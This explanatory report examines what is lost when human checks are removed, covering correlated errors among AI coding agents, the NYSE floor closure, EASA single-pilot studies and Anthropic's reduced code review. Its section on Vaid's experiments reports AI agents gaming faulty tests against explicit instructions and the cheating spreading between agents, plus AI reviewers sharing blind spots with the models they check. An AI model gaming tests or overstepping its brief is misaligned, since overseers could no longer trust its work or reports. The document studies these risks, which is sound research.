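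Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote their own version of a missile-defence program, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. This time, AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the versions made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

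Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, because two programs that make it outvote a correct one.

More independence doesn't always produce better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but a panel of only three leading models reached 93.3%. The panel of eleven did best on a second set of questions, about safety. An organisation therefore has to test a combination of models on its own work.

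### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by working around it.

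Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Wrongly accepting one piece of work can therefore lead to many more violations, which would be missed by counting each of a checker's mistakes separately.

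In another experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer read the work before it entered the record. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is evidence that a model can check work done by the same model, at least when a written rule clearly defines the error. However, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would prevent this.

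After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. A person who approves work before other agents can see it might therefore prevent more harm than one who audits it later. The experiments included no human reviewers, so they can't show whether a person would do this better than an AI.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it does in companies that use agents.

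### What AI reviewers and automatic checks can catch

AI systems can find many errors with no human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a 2025 contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, that banned human involvement. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 security flaws the organisers had planted, and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. These figures don't show how many of the flaws human reviewers would have found.

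An AI reviewer may also do better than a person if its brief is broader. In the radiology experiments described earlier, a second AI system with an open-ended brief recovered every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 eye doctors missed signs of iron poisoning because they had been asked whether the patient had a melanoma. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that replacing a narrowly instructed person with a broadly instructed AI could improve detection.

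Some checks need no judgement. A test compares a program's output with the expected result, and a formal proof establishes that a program meets its specification for every possible input. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that such checks are independent of an AI builder for the faults they cover, because they don't rely on a model's sense of what looks right. Researchers have produced a formal proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, although it relies on assumptions about the hardware and other software.

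These checks can't reveal that the specification is wrong. A payments program might provably pay every approved claim but also pay duplicates, because nobody thought to require a check for them. In Vaid's experiments, the mechanical check was faulty, and its approval encouraged cheating. Tests also aren't independent if the model that wrote the program writes them too, because it may build the same misunderstanding into both. People may still be needed to decide what a system should do, even if machines can check all of its code.

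### When a human check is independent

People learn differently from language models and so may make different mistakes, but they can lose this advantage by relying on the model. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors given wrong advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those given correct advice, whether the advice was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites another in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Neither experiment directly measured whether people and AI miss the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that human and AI errors will overlap more when reviewers see the AI's verdict before forming their own, but does not test this.

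The overlap can matter more than the reviewer's skill. Suppose two AI checkers let through 64 of 1,000 errors, as in the third row of the table above, and the company can add one more. All miss rates here are invented.

| Third checker | Share of all errors it misses alone | Share of the 64 errors it misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who works without AI | 40% | 40% | 26 |
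| Third AI system | 10% | 80% | 51 |
| Person who reads the AI verdicts first | 40% | 90% | 58 |

The unaided person, working alone, misses four times as many errors as the third AI, yet replacing that person with the AI would nearly double the number of errors that get through, from 26 to 51. This would be a threshold problem because the increase would happen all at once. If the person had gradually come to rely on the AI verdicts, most of the protection would already have been lost, and the replacement would slightly reduce the number of errors that get through.

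### Measuring independence

Organisations often treat a checker as independent if it comes from another team or supplier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring independence directly, with this ratio:

share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses ÷ share of separately planted flaws that it misses

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the builder and checker share blind spots. If a builder produces 100 flawed programs and the checker misses 20% of planted flaws but 50% of the builder's, the ratio is 2.5, and 50 flawed programs get through instead of the 20 expected from the planted flaws. The proposal is to calculate the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, recalculate it whenever either model changes, and keep the planted flaws secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The same method applies equally to human checkers.

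Goel and colleagues measure how much two models agree beyond chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the result is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

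The average correlation between judges can be a misleading measure of their independence. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together more often. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The researchers recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to check which judges fail together.

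All these methods depend on knowing the right answer in some cases. Planting flaws can provide some of these answers, but to find the builder's own mistakes, an organisation needs something other than the checker it is testing. In software, that might be a proof or a thorough set of tests. In fields where only an expert can tell whether a result is right, an organisation that has lost its last expert may be unable to find out whether its AI systems share a blind spot.

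## Evidence from removing floor traders and from proposals to remove a pilot

Laboratory experiments on AI checkers leave out the organisation around them. Occasionally an outside event removes people from a real process while the machines keep running. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because they can compare the process with a similar one that kept all its people, even though they did not choose when or where the removal happened. The 2020 closure of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) trading floor is one of the few such cases. Aviation regulators have instead tried to judge in advance what would be lost if airliners flew with one pilot.

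### The closure of the New York trading floor

By 2020 algorithms dominated share trading, but brokers on the NYSE floor still entered some orders by hand and dealt with one another face to face. The NYSE was the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still had human floor traders (University at Buffalo School of Management, *Not so fast, robots*, 2023). On 23 March 2020 the exchange closed the floor because two people there had tested positive for COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, note that earlier closures, such as the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had stopped all trading, so this was the first time the exchange had run without its floor.

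Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, an exchange that was already fully electronic. A plain before-and-after comparison would have blamed the closure for everything the pandemic did to markets that spring. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control stocks:

effect of the closure = change in NYSE stocks − change in Nasdaq stocks

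One of their measures was the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell a share. In an invented example, the average spread rises from 10 to 15 cents on the NYSE and from 10 to 14 cents on Nasdaq. The method attributes 4 cents of the NYSE rise to conditions that affected both exchanges and 1 cent to the closure.

Brogaard and colleagues found that spreads on NYSE stocks widened relative to the control stocks. Pricing errors, which measure how far trading prices stray from a share's underlying value, grew slightly, by 2% to 6%. At that rate, an average error of 10 cents would become 10.2 to 10.6 cents.

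The exchange later reopened the floor in two different partial steps. Brogaard and colleagues used the differences between them to investigate why the floor mattered, and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. According to Roesch in the University at Buffalo School of Management announcement, the floor also mattered because clients can give a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

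The comparison controls for pandemic effects that were equal in both groups of stocks, but not for effects on one group alone. Nasdaq lists many technology companies, while the NYSE lists more banks and oil companies. The US Federal Reserve also announced large emergency measures on the day the floor closed, which may have helped some industries more than others. Choosing similar stocks reduces this problem, and the reopenings reduce it further because any other explanation would also have to fit what happened on those dates.

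Floor trading had been declining for many years, but removing the remaining traders still had a measurable effect. The loss was therefore a threshold problem, though a small one. But the closure removed people only from the floor, and traders elsewhere could still place orders. It also lasted only about two months, too short for brokers to lose their skills or contacts. A permanent closure might do more harm for that reason, or less if traders found other ways to share what they knew.

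### Closing auctions with and without floor brokers

The NYSE and Nasdaq each hold a daily closing auction, which matches buyers and sellers at a single price. These auctions handle more than 10% of trading, and investment funds use the prices to value their holdings. Hu and Murphy studied auctions held from May 2011 to October 2018 and found that they worked worse on the NYSE, which has floor brokers, than on Nasdaq.

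Before the closing auction, each exchange publishes a running estimate of the closing price. Until 3:55 pm, five minutes before the close, the NYSE estimate was off by more than 1.05% on average, compared with 0.10% on Nasdaq. Closing prices also seemed less accurate on the NYSE, because about two-thirds of the price movement in the closing auction reversed the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq.

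Hu and Murphy trace the difference to the brokers' privileges. Ordinary traders had to submit their auction orders by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers could add or change a special type of order until ten seconds before the close. The NYSE also left these orders out of its published estimates until 3:55 pm, so other traders had to commit to their own orders without knowing about a large part of the auction.

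The floor closure stopped the special orders. The error in the estimated price at 3:55 pm then fell by about 31% relative to Nasdaq. The exchange had matched 84% of the final auction volume by that time, up from 56% before the closure. Both improvements disappeared after the floor reopened on 26 May.

Both studies can be right, because the floor may have helped trading during the day and harmed the auction at the end of it. They do seem to conflict on auction quality, which Roesch said also fell during the closure, but they may have measured it differently. Hu and Murphy found that early information predicted the auction's outcome better then, and an auction can become more predictable while its final price becomes less accurate.

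The closure removed the brokers and their privileges together, so the improvement doesn't show that human judgement had made the auctions worse. The NYSE could have kept the brokers and given them the same deadline as everyone else, but it had a financial reason not to. Hu and Murphy estimate that fees on the special orders brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. They also suggest that the privileges may partly subsidise firms that must keep spreads narrow during the day. So an organisation may keep a human step for reasons that have little to do with how well the person does the job.

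Market quality is only a partial measure of safety. A wider spread costs traders money but isn't a safety failure, and neither study tested whether floor traders would notice or stop an algorithm that had gone wrong. The closest thing to a stress test is Hu and Murphy's analysis of days when several kinds of financial contract expire together and orders surge. The surge made price estimates about 41% less accurate on the NYSE, which has people on its floor, but had no significant effect on Nasdaq. The NYSE's results may have been worse because outsiders were reluctant to compete against floor brokers who knew more than they did.

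### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

An airline can't remove pilots for two months as an experiment. Companies already run some taxis without drivers, but regulators of large passenger aircraft want evidence before airlines remove a pilot. Aircraft manufacturers brought two proposals to EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Under the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. Under the second, the plane would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. EASA's test for both is whether the flight would be at least as safe as one with two pilots at the controls.

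EASA hired the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and several partners to assess the risks of having only one pilot at the controls during cruise. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) lists situations that can arise in flight, such as a fuel leak, a sick passenger or a closed airspace. For each one, it examines what two pilots do now, what one pilot could do, and what would have to do the rest. It draws on published research, interviews with the industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

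Pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. Under current European guidance, a tired pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. Long flights often carry extra pilots so the crew can rest in turns. The proposal would extend the time alone to as much as 150 minutes, with no third pilot to fill the empty seat.

The table summarises four of the hazards that Rutten and colleagues examined.

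| Hazard | Contribution of an alert second pilot | Possible replacement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying falls ill or asleep | Notices, and takes over | Sensors, or regular visits by cabin crew | Sensors are less accurate than a colleague, and a visit every 15 minutes may come too late |
| The pilot flying makes a mistake | Cross-checks actions and decisions | Automatic checks, or the pilot's own second look | Machines can check only some predictable tasks, and people tend to miss their own errors |
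| An emergency needs both pilots | Helps at once | An alarm that wakes the resting pilot | Grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes |
| The cabin loses pressure | Is awake to put on an oxygen mask | Automatic descent | The resting pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask |

A second pilot is good at noticing when the other becomes ill. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, ranging from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. A pilot can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or a strange remark, and then ask a question. A system that monitors for odd control inputs can't detect incapacitation during a quiet cruise, when the pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time.

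A pilot flying alone would also have to stay seated for up to 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average. If the need became urgent while the other pilot was still groggy, neither would be fit to fly.

### Fatigue with one pilot and with two

A second pilot can act as a safeguard only while awake. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% of surveyed pilots had experienced microsleeps, very brief lapses into sleep, in the cockpit during the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and opposes smaller crews, ran the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that today's cockpits always have two alert pilots watching each other.

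An invented calculation shows how much a tired colleague can still add. Suppose a pilot is asleep for 1% of a 150-minute cruise period. The time with nobody awake is

150 minutes × share of time the first pilot sleeps × chance that the second is asleep at the same moment

| Crew | Time with nobody awake |
|---|---|
| One pilot | 90 seconds |
| Two pilots who doze independently of each other | 0.9 seconds |
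| Two pilots, where one is asleep 20% of the time that the other is | 18 seconds |

Pilots on the same flight share a schedule and a time of day, so the last row is more realistic than the one above it. As with AI checkers, shared weaknesses make a second check less valuable, but it still has some value. The calculation leaves out the possible benefit that solo cruise could let a pilot sleep properly and be more alert for the landing. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether pilots would be better rested overall.

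### What happened in the simulators

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning after a short night (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*). In two crews, one pilot rested for the full 150 minutes, and a simulated engine fire started 40 minutes after the rest ended. In the other three, a simulated airport closure interrupted the rest after 67 minutes, and the same fire started three minutes later.

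| Time from the fire warning | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clearing the warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Interrupted crews did the urgent actions nearly as fast as uninterrupted crews. They took longer to clear the warning, which isn't urgent, but much of the difference came from one crew that needed 11 minutes. In one interrupted crew, the pilot who had been resting did not feel fit to help, so his colleague did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

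The pilot left flying alone may have been the greater worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the two crews that completed the rest, the flying pilots' average sleepiness rating rose from 5 out of 9 at the start of the solo period to 8.5 after 90 minutes. The experiment banned coffee and snacks, which pilots would normally use to stay awake. Rutten and colleagues had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but had trouble recruiting, and five crews were too few for statistical tests.

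Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in a simulator of the Airbus A350, a newer and more automated aircraft. Each crew flew one flight on which a passenger's illness worsened and another on which two hydraulic systems failed. The resting pilot waited outside the simulator, awake. To imitate recovery from sleep, this pilot was supposed to leave all actions and decisions to the other pilot for 15 minutes after being called back.

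One pilot flying alone chose to divert to an airport that was closed. He discovered the mistake himself while explaining his decision to his returning colleague. The colleague helped by being someone to brief, and a count of errors caught by the second pilot would not include that help. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off a further warning.

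During the hydraulic failure, three of the nine pilots flying rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another gave ratings close to zero. Several pilots said the same failure would have been much harder to manage in an older aircraft. The returning pilots also found it hard to wait the required 15 minutes before helping, and six of the nine started early in the hydraulic scenario. A safety case that relies on groggy pilots staying out of decisions may therefore fail in a real emergency, when they would be most eager to join in.

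Nearly all the crews also raised peer pressure as a problem. A junior pilot may hesitate to wake a captain for something that might be trivial. In the illness scenario, pilots who called their colleague back early had less work later. Clear rules about when to wake the other pilot would help, but they can't cover every ambiguous case.

These experiments can reveal how solo cruise could go wrong, but not how often it would. The A350 study had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout, and pairs of pilots make mistakes too. Three crews left the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake, out of their landing calculations and so chose an airport about an hour further away. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

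### Why unproven safety is not proof of danger

Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than that solo cruise would cause more accidents. One reason for their conclusion was that manufacturers said they would equip their aircraft with systems to monitor the pilot and support briefings, but gave no details of how these would work, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how effective the systems would be.

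For some hazards, though, they had positive reasons to expect a loss of safety. Available sensors detect incapacitation less reliably than a colleague does, and nobody had found a technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking in general. Solo cruise in today's cockpits would therefore weaken these defences. The number of accidents this would cause is unknown, because most failures of a single defence don't end in an accident.

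Simulator trials could not settle the matter even if every one went well. When *n* independent trials produce no accident, the true accident rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

Nine crews flying two scenarios each make 18 trials. If all 18 had ended safely and the trials were independent, the rate of unsafe endings in such emergencies could still be around 15%, using the exact form of the rule. If normal flights have one fatal accident in every 5 million, it would take 15 million solo flights without one to show that the new rate was no higher. No one can collect that evidence before allowing solo flights, so a regulator has to compare the defences one by one.

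The outcome therefore depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. EASA requires those who want to remove a pilot to show that flights would be just as safe. If opponents instead had to prove that leaving one pilot alone during cruise was dangerous, the same evidence might not be enough to stop it. EASA's rule makes sense where an accident could kill hundreds of people, but it can also delay a change that turns out to be harmless.

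### One pilot for the whole flight

If no second pilot were resting on board, the aircraft would need another way to land safely when its only pilot was incapacitated. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident records from the 1980s. In charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely.

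The contrast shows what a second pilot can do, but it probably exaggerates what an airliner would lose today without one. Charter aircraft were generally smaller and simpler than airliners, and a lone pilot who recovered in time might never have appeared in accident records. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated, automatically or when a passenger presses a button.

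Rutten and colleagues describe several ways to replace the second pilot. A trained cabin crew member could act as a backup, but would have to keep up the necessary skills. Someone on the ground could supervise several flights and step in when needed, but that person might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded, and would depend on a secure radio link. Automation could take over more of the flying, but the pilot would then get less practice flying by hand.

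During take-off and landing, the aircraft is so close to the ground that a machine would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly and take control. It would also have to be able to abandon a take-off, or choose an airport and land there. Rutten and colleagues point out that an aircraft with these abilities could in effect fly itself. The technology needed to remove the second pilot safely would therefore go most of the way towards removing the first. The remaining pilot would mostly watch, and would be there to make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen, which is the combination Bainbridge warned about.

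Cross-checking between people is lost when the crew falls from two to one, a step before full automation. Fatigue is more gradual and tends to build up the longer a pilot flies alone. Solo cruise would also create a brief period of full automation if the pilot flying collapsed, because the autopilot would have to keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot woke up.

### Commercial interests and the position in 2026

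Manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to operate. Solo cruise could reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, but Rutten and colleagues found that the savings depend on regulators allowing two pilots to work longer shifts, and saw no sign that regulators would. Some pilots in the A350 study feared that allowing longer shifts would increase the pressure not to wake a resting colleague. If a flight could legally reach its destination only when both pilots got their planned rest, waking one of them might mean abandoning the trip.

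Airbus, Embraer and Dassault took part in the consultation for the EASA study, alongside airlines and pilots' associations. Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo (2025) report in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that EASA kept the project out of public events because the subject was so sensitive. AviTrader (2023) listed the Airbus A350 as suitable for solo cruise, and the Boeing 787 and 777X as potentially suitable.

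Unions that oppose smaller flight crews have both a safety argument and an interest in jobs. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots on every flight deck. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, also presents smaller crews as the start of wider staff cuts in aviation. Pilots would lose work if the proposals succeeded, but they know better than most people what the second pilot does. Their claims about particular hazards, such as missing cross-checks, match what the researchers found.

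EASA has postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In the meantime, it wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew, and to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots. EASA is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Testing the smart cockpit before reducing the crew keeps the second pilot as a fallback. These tests would produce good data on whether a sensor detects a drowsy pilot, but less on how pilots behave when they know they are alone.

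In September 2026, the United States tightened its rules for some much smaller aircraft. The FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

### The removal of the flight engineer

Airlines have reduced their crews before. Many older airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, hydraulics and other systems. New aircraft of the early 1980s automated much of this work. The main US pilots' union wanted to keep a third crew member, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new airliners safely. Two-pilot crews then became standard.

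Fatal accidents per flight have fallen a long way since 1981, while the flight engineer's seat has almost disappeared. This makes it implausible that removing flight engineers made airliners much more dangerous, as some had feared, but other improvements could hide a small increase in risk. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and nearby traffic, and crews trained more in simulators. Comparing two-person with three-person aircraft from the same years doesn't isolate the effect of removing the engineer either, because the three-person aircraft were mostly older designs.

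The case is a reason not to assume that every warning from a threatened profession will come true. It is weaker evidence for removing a second pilot. When the flight engineer left, machines took over a well-defined set of tasks, and two people remained who could check each other's decisions and take over if one fell ill. Removing the second pilot would leave nobody on the flight deck to do either. A lone pilot might also miss some of the flight engineer's help more than two pilots do, since dealing with failed hydraulics, which used to be the engineer's responsibility, pushed several pilots in the A350 simulator towards their limits.

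## Software companies' records of reducing human code review

Most software companies can drop a human check without a regulator's permission, which an airline would need to remove a pilot. Some companies have started doing so because AI agents now write code faster than people can read it. Their records show what real organisations do at full scale, which laboratory experiments can't. But companies choose which figures to publish, change many things at once, and rarely keep a comparable team working the old way.

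### The two jobs of code review

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposal before anyone *merges* it into the main version. Wang (2026) and two colleagues at Anthropic write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that review serves to find and fix faults before users receive the software and to spread understanding of the code across the team.

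The second job used to need no planning. *Agentic Code Review*, a post on the addyo newsletter, explains that review didn't fall behind because junior engineers took longer to write code than their senior colleagues took to read it. People learned how the whole system fitted together by reading one another's changes. An AI agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph.

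The number of changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a person needed 10 minutes to read each change, reading them all would have taken 52 full-time reviewers in May and 625 in September. In March, before that rise, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that each engineer's output had tripled in a year and that people were already only skimming many changes.

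### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. The team that develops it published its review process in October 2026. A change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, assembles the program and checks it for common mistakes. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work in progress, reviews the change.
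2. After someone opens a pull request, automatic checks run the tests again on several kinds of computer. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, asks for approval from no person, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.
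6. The automatic checks run once more on the latest version of the code with the change applied.
7. Anthropic's employees use the new version first. It then goes to users who receive the latest version, and later to those on a slower, more stable update channel.
8. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off a new feature, repair it, or *revert* the change, which means removing it from the code.

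*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's critique of the review process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automatic checks among the parts of the code that a person must always review. An AI agent's approval never counts as human approval.

The team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for reviewers. Reverts and incidents are the limit because reducing review saves no time if people spend the saved hours fixing what bad code broke.

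When only the author is involved, no one else checks the change. When the classifier requires no approval, the change goes ahead by default and people can only undo it, so they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This shift happens in a single step for any one kind of change, but gradually for the team as a whole, because the classifier can exempt one kind after another.

### Whether "a human read it" is a good measure of risk

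Wang and colleagues call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check is most likely to catch it. A misspelt label carries far less risk than a change to the billing system, so requiring a person to read both uses scarce attention on the label.

Anthropic's earlier figures, reported in March, support the argument. The share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. Many of the 84% that previously received none may have been fine, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a fault, but the rise suggests that human reviewers had been overlooking things worth mentioning.

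The argument depends on knowing in advance what could go wrong. Suppose 20 of 2,000 changes are dangerous and the classifier labels a tenth of those 20 as safe. Two dangerous changes then skip human approval, and they are likely to be the hardest to recognise as dangerous. A person who reads every change might notice something odd in one that looks harmless, but a person who reads only what the classifier flags never sees the changes it wrongly labels as safe.

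Anthropic gives its customers more cautious instructions. Its course on using AI in review tells them that AI findings do not approve or block a change on their own and that a person responsible for the code must still approve it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that its own staff still rely on people for legal questions, product taste and security-sensitive code, but that the list may change with the next model.

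### What the revert figures can show

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These figures make it unlikely that moving most code review to machines caused a large increase in visible breakage, but they don't show that human review had been adding nothing.

The total number of reverts may have risen even though the share of changes reverted fell. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, a team with 50 reverts among 1,000 changes would have gone to 60 among 2,000. Merges actually more than doubled and the share fell by more than 40%, so the total could have gone either way. The total is what affects users, though the share is a better measure of the quality of each change.

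The comparison also has no control group. Researchers could compare the New York exchange without its floor traders to Nasdaq, but no second Claude Code team kept the old rules. Meanwhile, the models improved and the software underneath Claude Code changed. Claude Code's staff told the developer Simon Willison that they had rewritten Bun, the program on which Claude Code runs, in another programming language. Willison notes that Anthropic seems to have started shipping that version to all users on 17 June, early in the period the figures cover.

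An invented example shows how a better model could hide the cost of removing reviewers:

| Arrangement | Faulty changes per 100 | Caught by people | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, with human review | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| September, better model, no human review | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| September, better model, with human review | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The rate at which faults get through falls by 40% between the first row and the second. In September, however, twice as many faults get through as would have if people had still been reviewing. A published record contains only the first two rows.

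The mix of changes may also have shifted toward small ones, because agents make it worthwhile to submit many minor improvements that nobody would have made before. Small changes are probably less likely to need reverting.

Reverts also undercount faults. The team can repair a fault or switch off the affected feature without reverting the change. Some faults cause no visible trouble for a long time. In paddo's own projects, a flaw in how a program handled file names would have let one user read another's files. Software with such a flaw runs normally, so nobody has a reason to revert the change until someone discovers the leak. Reverting it then prevents further leaks but doesn't undo earlier ones.

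### AI reviewers built on one model

As paddo points out, every AI reviewer in the team's process is Claude, so the agents that vote on a finding may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. Experiments have found shared blind spots in other models. To test whether Claude has them too, paddo went through five weeks of logs from projects in which another company's model reviews changes after Claude does. The logs contained 51 cases in which a second model's review could be matched to a change Claude had already reviewed. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of these cases and a serious one in 29. One serious bug made the software count a refund twice after a payment timed out.

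The count is rough, as paddo says. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also judged which of the second model's findings were real, and rejected about a quarter. We can't tell from the logs how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found. In a separate experiment by paddo, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time, which suggests that repeating Claude's review would have missed some bugs.

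The Claude Code team looks for weaknesses in its AI reviewer by turning every past incident into a test case, and it rejects any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions that doesn't raise the score. An O'Reilly article reports that the product's head, Cat Wu, also had the team plot the thoroughness of the AI review against the number of bugs it found, and chose the most thorough version. Both methods measure the reviewer against bugs that somebody has already found. The incident test doesn't cover a kind of fault that has never caused a noticed incident, however often the reviewer misses it.

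More AI review can also do harm. The AI company Imbue (2026) had an AI reviewer examine 15 programming tasks that an AI had completed correctly. The reviewer raised issues in 8, mostly asking for more tests. When another agent acted on the comments, it broke one of the correct solutions by changing more than the reviewer had asked for. One case in 15 is too few to estimate a rate. The Claude Code team had a related problem when one of its changes went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, so a person still handles changes that AI review fails to settle.

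According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team acknowledges that one of its controls is still missing.

### The loss of shared understanding

InfoQ also reports the team's view that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code software. This was probably always true of large programs. Safety depends more on whether somebody understands each part well enough to repair it when the AI can't.

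Review used to produce such people, but several newer habits at Anthropic make that less likely. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes an agent commonly handling reviewers' comments and failed checks while the author of a change does something else. The author may return to find the change corrected without having worked out what was wrong. The O'Reilly article describes how Wu learned of one change only because her own Claude detected that a colleague's Claude had already merged it.

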